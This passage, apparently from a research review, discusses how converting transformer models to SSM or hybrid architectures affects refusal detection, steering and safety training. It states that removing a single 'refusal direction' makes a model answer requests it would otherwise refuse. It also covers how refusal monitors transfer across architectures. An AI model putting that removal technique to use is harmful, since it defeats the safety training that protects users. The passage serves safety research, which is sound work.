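The evidence is better for tools that detect and control refusal. In a transformer, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the vectors that pass between blocks, and removing that direction makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared transformers with SSMs, other recurrent models and hybrids. It found that a simple rotation lines up one model's internal vectors with another's, and that a detector of harmful requests trained on a transformer then also worked on an SSM. Steering models with the refusal direction also made jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) less successful in all four families. But researchers have to estimate the direction again for each architecture, so a monitor built for the original model would probably need refitting after a conversion,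 though not redesigning.

Conversion could plausibly weaken a model's safety behavior. Distillation often uses ordinary web text, which contains few dangerous requests followed by refusals. It also contains few multiple-choice questions, and Bao's model lost most of its ability to answer those while its average loss looked healthy. Refusals could suffer in the same way. A model with a fixed-size state might also lose track of safety instructions given at the start of a long conversation, much as converted models lose track of numbers hidden in long texts. Both are guesses, but they would be easy to check.

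In the largest conversions, the developers started from a base model and redid the post-training, so there was no finished safety training for the conversion to damage. The same post-training may not work as well on the new architecture, however. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.1 with V3.2-Exp would be a good way to check, since they had the same post-training, but the published comparisons cover general quality and long documents, not safety. If a conversion included training on trillions more tokens, tests for dangerous abilities would have to be repeated anyway, because the extra training could have made the model more capable.
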